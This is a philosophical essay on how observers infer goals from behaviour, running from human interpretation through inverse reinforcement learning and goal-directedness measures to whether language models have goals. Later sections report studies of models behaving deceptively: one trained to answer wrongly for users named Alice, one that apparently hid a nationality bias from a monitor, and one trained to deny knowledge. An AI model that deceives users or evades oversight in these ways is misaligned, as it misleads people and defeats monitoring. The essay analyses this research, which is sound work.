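The third case concerns villages in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Between neighbouring regions, the proportion of mothers who never breastfed varied by up to 30 per cent, and infant deaths varied with it. Grüne-Yanoff thinks the villagers could have noticed this. One woman who had moved to Bavaria from the north was threatened when she breastfed, so it may have been rational for her to give in. But he finds no evidence that most mothers were under such pressure, and concludes that they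 simply copied the women around them.

Grüne-Yanoff argues that interpreters can choose between paint and juice without requiring people to be rational. He considers the rationality requirement only a useful first guess. Scientists in every field have data that fit several theories, and they choose between the theories by simplicity and plausibility. If the assumption that someone is rational leads to bad predictions, we can drop part of it. For instance, Thomas Schwartz has shown how to connect preferences to choices systematically even when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, though Davidson thought that preferences would then lose their meaning.

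These arguments refute the claim that we can explain only what is rational, but they are weaker against the idea that explanation needs a background of rationality. We understand the mistake in the card task because we assume that people understood the instructions, wanted to give the right answer and could see the letters. Moreover, McDowell says only that actions must "approximate" what reason requires. Grüne-Yanoff replies that norms of rationality don't distinguish bad reasoning from worse reasoning. This is doubtful, because someone who turns over only the A has done half of what the test requires, while someone who turns over only the B has done none of it.

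A more serious problem is that the intelligibility requirement is too easy to meet. Quinn's radio man intends to turn on a radio whenever he believes that it is off. This rule is general and doesn't lead to every conclusion, so his behaviour is intelligible in Grüne-Yanoff's sense, although we can't see its point. If "others do it" was only a trigger for the German mothers, their case is similar, and the explanation of their behaviour is a perfectly good explanation by mere tendency. If they thought that there must be something to be said for the custom, their behaviour had a point and was less irrational than Grüne-Yanoff suggests. The wishful thinker is different again, because we understand her by knowing what it is to dread something, even though her dread is no evidence about the weather.

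Grüne-Yanoff is right that an explanation can cite beliefs and desires without presenting the action as rational. McDowell is also right that some explanations do more than place an action under a rule. But we can give such an explanation without approving of the action as rational, since we can see the point of a spiteful remark without thinking that reason required it or came close to requiring it.

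### The danger of projecting our own values

If Sally is an ordinary human being, it may not matter much whether we expect her to recognise a tomato because she ought to or because people generally do. It matters more if she is unusual. An interpreter who assumes that everyone has sensible values will be tempted to use her own values as the standard, and may then mistake an unfamiliar aim for an error.

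In many parts of the world, some women eat clay during pregnancy. An interpreter who had never heard of this might conclude that they mistook the clay for food, just as the man mistook the paint for juice. She would be inventing a false belief so that she could attribute a familiar desire. The women know that it is clay. Some say that they crave its taste or that it settles the stomach, which lets an outsider see the point of eating it even if she doesn't want any herself. Anscombe asked for the same kind of explanation from the man who wanted a saucer of mud. The requirement that we see a point in someone's ends is therefore much safer if it means a point we could come to see with her help, rather than one we already recognise.

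Lewis anticipates the complaint that what Karl ought to want is only our opinion, and replies by asking whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold instead. An interpreter does have to start from her own view of what is worth wanting, but she can still doubt that Karl shares it, and Lewis's allowance for the effects of upbringing gives her a reason to. Lewis later admitted, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that he had stated the problem too individualistically. Karl isn't the only one of his kind, so an interpreter can compare him with others. Such comparisons would help with the women who eat clay, but not with someone whose values were unlike anybody else's.

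Even the standard of rationality might be in doubt for a truly alien mind. Williams says that his theory should apply to such minds, but that we would need either an account of alien psychology and rationality or a theory of rationality free of assumptions about human minds; we have neither. Davidson concluded that if we can't find a coherent and plausible pattern in what others think and do, we give up the chance of treating them as persons. Grüne-Yanoff fairly replies that wanting to see others as persons may be an ethical reason to favour some explanations, but isn't evidence that those explanations are true.

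Interpreters can also make the opposite mistake and attribute strange values to people who have ordinary ones. Parents in the German villages grieved when their children died, which is good evidence that they valued them. An outsider who counted infant deaths there might still have decided that the mothers cared little for their babies. It is much more likely that the parents were wrong about the custom, or had never questioned it.

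An interpreter can reduce both risks by correcting the supposed false belief and watching how the person responds. She could brush some of the liquid from the can onto a wall while the man who drank it watches. If he wanted juice, he should stop drinking. If he keeps drinking, she could say that he doesn't trust his eyes, and after the next demonstration, that he thinks she is tricking him. Each explanation is possible, but they become less believable as they accumulate, and at some point she should accept that he wants to drink paint, or wants something that drinking it will get him.

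One of Ana's colleagues might need to do the same. If he cares only about promotion at work, he may suppose that she laughed at the manager because she had forgotten that the manager decides on hers. If he reminds her, and she says she knew all along and defends her friend again the following week, he will have to consider that something matters more to her than it does to him.

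## Inferring a goal from a record of choices

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study a mathematical version of the interpreter's problem, in which the only evidence is a record of what an agent did in each situation. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal or a program. A solution would help machines learn what people want by watching them, and help people work out which goals, if any, explain a machine's behaviour.

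In this work, a *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state or outcome. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, a programmer supplies the reward function and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define *inverse* reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

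### Many rewards for one record

More than one goal almost always fits a record of choices. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each state. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, because nothing the agent does could earn it more. The hypothesis that the agent wants nothing therefore fits any record. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, also leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is a harmless change of scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other ambiguities concern the goal itself. For example, a robot that always goes down a corridor to a kitchen might get its reward for reaching the kitchen or for being in the corridor.

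Ng and Russell call this problem *degeneracy*. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they look for a reward function that makes the observed policy optimal and also has other useful properties, preferring one under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes a reward function that is zero everywhere, since all policies then do equally well. But the rule selects an informative answer without giving any evidence that it is true, because the agent might care very little which way things go.

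For some purposes, the ambiguity does not matter. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can perform nearly as well as the expert it watches, by the expert's own standard, even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. A robot that copies the trip down the corridor will do fine as long as the kitchen stays where it is, but if someone moves the kitchen, the robot will need to have inferred what the trip was for.

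Moving the kitchen would also help an observer find this out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that an observer can resolve the ambiguity when an agent's choices are partly random in a particular way. The observer can do this by watching the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different *discount factors*, which measure how much an agent cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones. However, the observer has to know how the agent turns its goal into choices.

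### Planners and rewards

People often choose badly in systematic ways, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the agent's competence as unknown too. They call the rule that turns a reward function *R* into a policy *π* a *planner*, *p*, which includes all of the agent's skill and biases, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The observer knows *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*, which is like knowing only that two numbers multiply to make twelve.

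Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every state, which is the best evidence behaviour could provide. Even this doesn't reveal the person's goal, because every reward function fits the same choices given some planner, meaning a way of turning goals into actions. A man who reads every evening may love reading and be good at getting what he wants, or he may long to play the trumpet and be hopeless at pursuing it.

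The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Dennett's demand for a special story behind any strange belief or desire works in a similar way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy whatever:

- **A perfect maximiser.** The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does in each state and 0 for anything else. The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
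- **A perfect minimiser.** The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- **A planner that ignores reward.** It produces the same policy whatever the reward function is, so the reward might as well be zero everywhere.

On the first interpretation, the person always wanted to do exactly what she did. On the second, she hated everything she did, and did it for that reason. The third formally describes a mere tendency, since she would have behaved the same way under a different reward function.

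These pairs are absurd as accounts of a human life, but they are about as simple as any pair that fits. If a program produces a fitting pair, a little extra code that applies the planner to the reward function will make it produce the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. We can build each of the three degenerate pairs from the policy with a few lines of code, so none of them can be much more complex than the policy.

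A related argument applies to the true planner and reward function, whatever they are. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program that specifies them hardly gets longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether a mother who looks after her children wants them to do well or badly.

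The pair we would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what people want from mistakes like this has to specify the size of each mistake. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part informally and present the conclusion as a conjecture. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language with a one-character name for the true pair. The argument about reversed signs is stronger, because it requires only a language that can express a minus sign briefly.

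Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that she can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity and Lewis's shared basic values are examples. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what someone wants is a fact about her, even if we can't determine it from her behaviour.

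### An agent that picks A nine times out of ten

A small example shows how much an observer can learn by experiment. A machine has two levers. Lever A delivers juice and lever B delivers water. An agent presses A 90 per cent of the time. A common model of imperfect choice gives the probability of pressing A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*bD*)).

Here *D* is the reward advantage of A over B, and *b*, which describes the planner, is the agent's sensitivity to that advantage. An agent with a large positive *b* nearly always takes the better option. With *b* = 0 it chooses at random, and with a negative *b* it favours the worse option.

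If P(A) is 0.9, then exp(−*bD*) is 1/9, and *bD* is about 2.2. The record determines this product but not *b* or *D* separately. The record also fits an agent that just has a fixed habit of pressing A, to which the formula doesn't apply. The observer now swaps the drinks so that A delivers water and B delivers juice, which changes the sign of *D*.

| Agent | *b* | *D* before the swap | Presses A before | Presses A after |
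|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, strong preference | 1 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| Maximiser, weaker preference but more sensitive | 2 | 1.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Minimiser | −1 | −2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| Fixed habit | – | – | 90% | 90% |

The swap is the same kind of test as telling Ana that her laughter harms her friend. It identifies the agent acting from habit but doesn't distinguish between the other three. Doubling the difference in reward wouldn't distinguish between them either, because all three would choose the juice lever about 99 per cent of the time.

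The two maximisers differ mostly in the units used to measure their preferences. The observer can still compare the strengths of an agent's preferences if its sensitivity is the same in every choice. Suppose the agent presses A rather than a third lever, C, 73 per cent of the time. Then *bD* is about 1 for that choice, compared with 2.2 for A over B, so the agent's preference for A over B is 2.2 times as strong as its preference for A over C, whatever *b* is. The comparison fails if the agent chooses carefully in one case and carelessly in the other.

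The maximisers want juice, while the minimiser wants water but reliably goes for juice. To rule out the minimiser, the observer has to assume that *b* is positive, meaning that the agent tends to pursue what it wants. We make this assumption about people all the time, but for a very simple program there may be no fact that makes it right or wrong. If a program gives each lever a number and presses the lever with the lowest, we can call the numbers rewards and the program a minimiser, or call the numbers penalties and say that the program keeps them low.

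The swap is also weaker evidence against habits than the table suggests. It rules out a habit of pressing A, but someone could reply that the agent's habit all along was to press whichever lever delivers juice, which fits both halves of the experiment. The observer can test this new habit, perhaps by hiding the juice or making the agent work for it, but her opponent can again adjust the habit to fit. She can refute any particular habit that makes a definite prediction in advance, but she cannot rule out all planners that ignore reward. This is why complete knowledge of the policy did not help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer.

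But it matters less and less whether we call the behaviour a habit. An agent that finds the juice wherever it is, learns new ways to get it and stops when it runs out behaves as we would expect if it treated juice as a reason. It might still be like Quinn's radio man, who pursues something without seeing any point in it.

### A score for goal-directedness

One could also ask how well a proposed goal predicts an agent's behaviour, which is a more modest question than what the agent's goal is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a score for how much attributing a goal to a system helps us predict its behaviour.

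In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They ask how goal-directed this behaviour is with respect to a proposed *utility function*, which plays the same role as a reward function and is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They calculate the score in three steps.

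1. For each level of success the mouse could have, they find the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. In this way they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. With two options, the policy has the same form as the formula for the levers.
2. They pick the policy that best predicts what the mouse does. Here it is the one that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
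3. They take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same figure for a coin toss. This gives −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. A system also scores zero for any goal that its choices can't affect.

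In the lever example, if the drinks never move, all four agents score about 0.37 for getting juice, including the one with the fixed habit. If the observer swaps the drinks half the time, the three agents that respond to them still score 0.37, but the one with the fixed habit scores zero, because knowing where the juice is no longer helps to predict which lever it will press. So the score can distinguish a habit from a goal if the environment varies enough, but it can't distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance. This would identify an agent that avoids juice, but not one that dislikes juice and goes for it anyway.

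They also tested the score in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two sides, although the agent still behaved optimally. This makes sense if the score measures evidence of trying, since success at an easy task is weak evidence. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent, instead of supplying one, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal, so the narrower goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its moves better than its actual goal did.

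That result shows why a high score does not identify the true goal. The choice of what to measure matters even more. The agent with the fixed habit scores zero for getting juice but 0.37 for the supposed goal of having lever A down. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any policy with no randomness gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as its goal, so it again counts as a perfect maximiser. They therefore recommend measuring goals over outcomes, not actions. A system may also score low because nobody thought of the goal it was pursuing.

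### Objections to the score

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern cases in which a goal makes no difference to what the agent should do. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering at random. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole has no reason to go left rather than right. They object that every policy is then equally goal-directed. But the score is supposed to measure evidence of a goal, and every policy correctly scores zero in these cases because the mouse's movements give us no such evidence.

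Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want this piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. An experimenter can distinguish some of these goals by replacing the cheese with bread or by feeding the mouse first, but she can always describe the goal in more detail than she has tested. We face the same difficulty when we interpret people, as the perverse explanations of Sally's tomato-picking showed. We manage because we have some idea of what people care about, but we have much less idea of what an unfamiliar machine might care about.

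Another objection is that the score is hard to apply to agents that respond to each other. Imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and see each other move. If one heads away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagrams behind the score can't contain loops in which each mouse's decision depends on the other's. Letting each mouse react only to the other's previous move would avoid the loop. But its behaviour would still depend on what it expected the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible moves grows.

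Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained two kinds of classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither did better than chance. They think this is because networks can achieve the same goal in very different ways, but they admit that the problem may lie with their classifiers. These failures are weak evidence that nothing could read a goal from a network's internal workings. Sorting points into groups is also hardly a goal in the sense that matters here.

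Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the model we use to describe it, not the system alone. That seems right, but the score can still be objective. It is an objective fact, for example, that a train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Likewise, once we have fixed the environment and the outcomes to consider, how well a utility function predicts the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on who measures it. But there is no agreed way to choose that environment and those outcomes. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

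### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

A high score is also evidence only about the situations in which someone measured it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour beyond those situations. They start with an easy case, in which the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. The agent always takes the option it expects to be best, and it is right about the effects of its choices in the environment where she has watched it. She doesn't know what effects it would expect in other environments.

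Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Forty per cent of patients have blood pressure at one level, and the rest at another. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to the first level. Their figures are as follows.

- Among the 40 per cent who were already at that level, everyone does well on treatment 1 and half do well on treatment 0. These groups make up 40 and 20 per cent of all patients.
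- The other 60 per cent have never been at that level, so the record doesn't show how either treatment would work for them there.
- With the drug, treatment 1 could therefore succeed for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

The advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues describe two possible internal models of the system that both match the record perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would succeed for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, while in the other the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. So the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose, even though she knows its goal and it has never made a mistake.

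She would be better off if the new situation resembled the old one. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had already been at the first level, so that only 10 per cent were unknown. If one treatment had worked at that level for 80 per cent of all patients and another for 50 per cent, the first would be sure to do better, since the second could reach 60 per cent at most. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't exclude any choice if she knows only that something about the patients will change, and not how.

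They then relax the assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the old environment may be slightly wrong, the range in one example widens from between −0.4 and 0.8 to between −0.55 and 0.88. The problem is greater if the system has learned to pursue a *proxy*, something that differs from the intended goal but went along with it in training. If the observer doesn't know how the proxy relates to the intended goal, the range runs from −1 to 1, which gives her no information. If she knows that the proxy correctly identifies at least 90 per cent of the patients who are well, the range shrinks to between −0.64 and 0.82.

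Another of their results concerns fairness. They call a system fair in its own view if, according to its internal model, a decision would have been just as good had the person belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with a system that is fair in this sense, so an observer could never prove from behaviour alone that a system is unfair in this sense. She also can't show that it is close to fair. The definition is narrow, and she could still find that the system treats one group worse, but she would not know whether its model represented that treatment as unfair.

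### What extra assumptions and evidence buy

The formal work adds a third unknown to the paint drinker's beliefs and desires: how well an agent turns them into action. Bellot and colleagues at first treat only the agent's beliefs about new situations as unknown, while Armstrong and Mindermann do so for the agent's goal and competence.

An observer can identify an agent's goal from its choices if she assumes enough. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which behavioural experiments can do this in principle. The agent must see everything relevant, choose optimally and carry its goal over perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think agents built from language models are unlikely to meet these conditions,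 so they combine behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what such evidence could add. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the unlikely pair. Either goal would explain her call, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

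If Alice were a program, we could look at the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was high. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was low. But we would have to check that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning represented that, because a programmer can give a variable any name. In a brain or a trained network, nobody has labelled the states at all. We could find out what the quantity represents by changing the cards and Bob's manner separately and seeing which affects it. We could also let Alice see Bob's cards before she decides. If she then folds when she is sure to lose, she probably wants the money, assuming she is trying to get what she wants.

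## Whether language models act on goals or only show tendencies

A *language model* is a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further to answer people as a helpful assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. When they let the model run programs, search files or send messages, they call the result an agent. People readily say that such a system wants to finish a task or is trying to please them. Researchers disagree about whether it has goals or only tendencies to produce certain words and actions.

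Some of what language models do is clearly a mere tendency. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes what happened when someone asked the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model worked out the sum and concluded that the statement was correct. It then began its answer by calling the statement incorrect, but took this back in the next line and apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute the error to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic, perhaps because the model treats them as trick questions. The bias prevailed even though the model had just written down a conclusive reason for saying "Yes". The correction does seem to respond to the sum, so even this short answer is a mixed case.

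### Goals in a memory file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some existing systems can have desires. They mainly discuss *language agents*, in which a program surrounds the model and keeps written records of the agent's observations, desires and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant's program stored the inhabitant's observations and used the model to pick out important memories, draw conclusions from them and plan the day. One inhabitant started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited other inhabitants, asked what activities they would like, and changed its plans to suit their answers.

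On many theories of desire, this agent wanted to hold the party. It was disposed to do what would bring the party about if its beliefs were true, and on some theories that is what wanting something means. Interpretationists can add that nothing else explains what those conversations had in common. Other philosophers require an inner representation that helps to cause the behaviour, and the agent has one, written in English in its memory file. The main exceptions are theories that tie desire to conscious experience, such as the view that to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it.

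Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then apply a popular theory of wellbeing, on which someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. If the agent wants a party, holding one may therefore be good for it. They don't claim to have proved this, but they think our uncertainty should make us reconsider how we treat such systems.

The step from desire to wellbeing is the weakest part of the argument. The philosopher Chris Heathwood holds that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she is genuinely attracted to the thing, not just disposed to pursue it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted when it acts by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals rather than from rote habit. But Quinn's radio man could reason this way too, and we still couldn't see what appeals to him about having radios on. The party planner also seems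 to fail Watson's test for valuing, because it would presumably drop its plans without regret if a programmer deleted the line about the party. It may therefore have a desire that explains the invitations, but that doesn't show that the party would benefit it.

### Stability and practice

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They argue that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to have beliefs and desires. They are impressed by coding agents, which split a task into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. But the agent gets its goal from the user's instructions and often starts each session with no memory of the last one. Training may also have left it with competing tendencies and no clear order of priority.

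They consider instability potentially the most serious problem, since a slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a new agent, so the agent playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent was writing yesterday. Another is that the model has a single stable goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, and that it contradicts itself because it is lying, not because it lacks beliefs. This second reply is too easy unless we can say in advance which answers would please which users. Otherwise it can be adjusted to fit any answer, just as an opponent can always adjust the habit of pressing whichever lever delivers juice to fit the record.

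The reason a model's behaviour varies also matters more than the fact that it varies. A good tutor will answer differently if a student says she is a beginner, because that is a reason to explain things differently. Variation counts against a goal when it depends on something that nobody would treat as a reason, such as the order of two options or a stray space. The other difficulties seem less serious. An employee may get her goals from her manager and still want to do the job well, and the Smallville agents kept their memories from one day to the next.

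Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, pay more attention to how a disposition arises. A thing has *object-centred* dispositions, such as fragility, just because of what it is made of. *Agent-centred abilities*, such as playing chess or sitting on command, take practice. A dog learns to sit on command by trying to do what its owner wants and gradually adjusting to feedback, and it loses the ability if it goes long enough without being given commands. They argue that systems built from logical rules have only object-centred dispositions, but that reinforcement learning can produce agent-centred abilities, which they think differ from human ones. They don't apply this to language models, but developers now commonly use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training these models.

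The trouble with this proposal is that we can't tell from a disposition's history how it works now. Anyone with the file can copy a trained model, and the copy has the original's abilities without having practised them. Kasirzadeh and McGeer discuss a similar case, an exact physical duplicate of an animal, and reply that living creatures lose their abilities if they don't use them, but a stored model keeps its abilities without using them. Both also count habits as agent-centred abilities, so practice can produce mere tendencies as well as reason-responsive dispositions. Claude's "No" to simple sums presumably came from training too.

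### Traits defined by behaviour alone

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a trait without reference to inner states, as a score calculated from a record of a model's inputs and responses. For example, a model's truthfulness might be the percentage of questions it answers truthfully. A model has a trait *consistently* if the score varies little from one sample of inputs to another. These definitions alone treat helpfulness and giggliness as the same kind of trait.

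Their definition of intention is more demanding. Suppose a user has a headache and the model suggests a painkiller. The experimenters then tell the model that the user has already taken one. If the model now suggests something different, they say it intended the user to take the painkiller. To score well for helpful intentions, it has to switch to another helpful suggestion, such as resting in a quiet room. They used GPT-4 to write multiple-choice questions like this. The smallest models scored lowest, while GPT-4, two of the Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models came close to a perfect score.

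This is the test we used on Ana, when her friend told her that her laughter was making things worse. But a model might pass it without aiming at anything. In ordinary writing, people seldom advise someone to take a pill he has just said he took. A model that had learned only this fact would also change its advice. The test can also miss real intentions. A doctor may tell a patient to rest because of both a headache and a sprained ankle. If the headache goes away, she will still tell him to rest, although relieving the headache was one of her aims.

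Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their claims depend on how one measures a trait through behaviour, and that multiple-choice questions reveal only part of what a model would do. Their approach is useful for comparing models without making claims about the models' minds, but it doesn't establish whether a helpful answer came from a goal or from a large collection of verbal habits.

### Motives that belong to a character

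Marks and colleagues suggest that we may find motives in a character the network simulates, even if the network itself wants nothing. Predicting how a story continues requires modelling what its characters want, so early training teaches a network to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, we can sensibly ask what the Assistant wants, as we can with someone in a novel. Some evidence for this comes from patterns of activity that appear inside a model when it processes text about sycophantic or secretive people. When researchers artificially strengthened one of these patterns, the Assistant became sycophantic or secretive as well.

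Comparing the Assistant to a fictional character raises a problem. Elizabeth Bennet turns down Mr Collins because she could never be happy with him, but the words are on the page because Jane Austen wrote them. When an agent deletes a file, the file is really gone, and a character's motives can explain this only if they helped cause the deletion. The best reply is that the network produces its next words using representations of what the Assistant wants, so these representations are among the causes. But something else in the network might also be influencing the outcome.

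Marks and colleagues treat this as an open question. In their example, developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, a character who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it might normally play Alice but switch to Bob, a character who knows of nothing after 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the model misleads the user although neither character is lying. We could know everything about Alice's and Bob's motives without understanding why the model switches between them.

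They also describe an experiment in which a model's preferences showed up when it wasn't writing as the Assistant. The model had to continue an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide which task to set. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant calculating how to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. It showed the same tendency across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, whereas the network Anthropic had made it from was usually close to even. So the later training changed what the model wrote as the user. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or the network may have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way. The experiment can't distinguish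 between these explanations.

### Why animals are easier to interpret

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares language models with animals. A dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The paper suggests seeing what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably only learned a response.

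It can be unclear whether a language model is acting on a goal or only showing a tendency. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, although its behaviour looks like deception. More complicated behaviour is harder to classify. In another study, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been hiding its bias from the monitor, or it might only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about those applicants.

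Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's intentional stance and point out that we can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. With animals, we already know much about the desires, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain most of them. We don't know what drives a language model has, if any. Saying that it wants to do well on its training objective is like saying that a rabbit wants to spread its genes. Evolution favoured rabbits that did so, but rabbits don't think about spreading their genes.

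Models also lack a clear boundary between speech and action. If a man says that a ladder is safe but refuses to climb it, his refusal is evidence that he doesn't believe what he says. A chatbot that says the ladder is safe in one conversation and unsafe in another has only made two statements, and we have no obvious way to tell which reflects its belief. If it calls the ladder unsafe after we tell it that a rung is broken, it may have come to believe this, or it may be playing a part or lying. Agents that use tools are easier to interpret in one respect, because their actions can contradict what they say.

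Researchers have one big advantage over people who study animals, which is that they can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail at a time. But Smith and colleagues warn that a change meant to alter only the model's incentives may alter its beliefs or start it role-playing.

### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues simplified this kind of test by giving a model a goal and a map. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small, publicly released OpenAI model, to move one step at a time to a goal square in a grid with walls. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like. The model could always see the whole grid, so missing information about the map couldn't explain its mistakes.

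In the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the model's moves were among the best available, compared with 79 per cent in the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 67 per cent of its moves were among the best in the densest mazes. More importantly, its performance didn't change significantly when the experimenters rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. A model with a fixed habit of going right or up would have failed these tests. When the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door, it reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

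The experimenters then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key 17 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of its bad moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key on 67 per cent of its attempts. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games that keys usually bring progress. If so, the model had two dispositions. Its route to the goal varied with the walls and the position of the goal, but its tendency to go for the key persisted even when the key was useless.

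They also looked inside the model using *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity. The best probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly, and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the model's bad moves would have been good ones if the probe's map had been the real one. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal using a mistaken map. But some of these matches could be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is correct.

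The evidence that the model uses this map is also weak. When the experimenters replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else, its choices changed only if they did this in every layer at once. A probe can find information that the model does not use in its decisions. The behavioural results are therefore better evidence that the model pursued a goal, although its instructions had supplied that goal.

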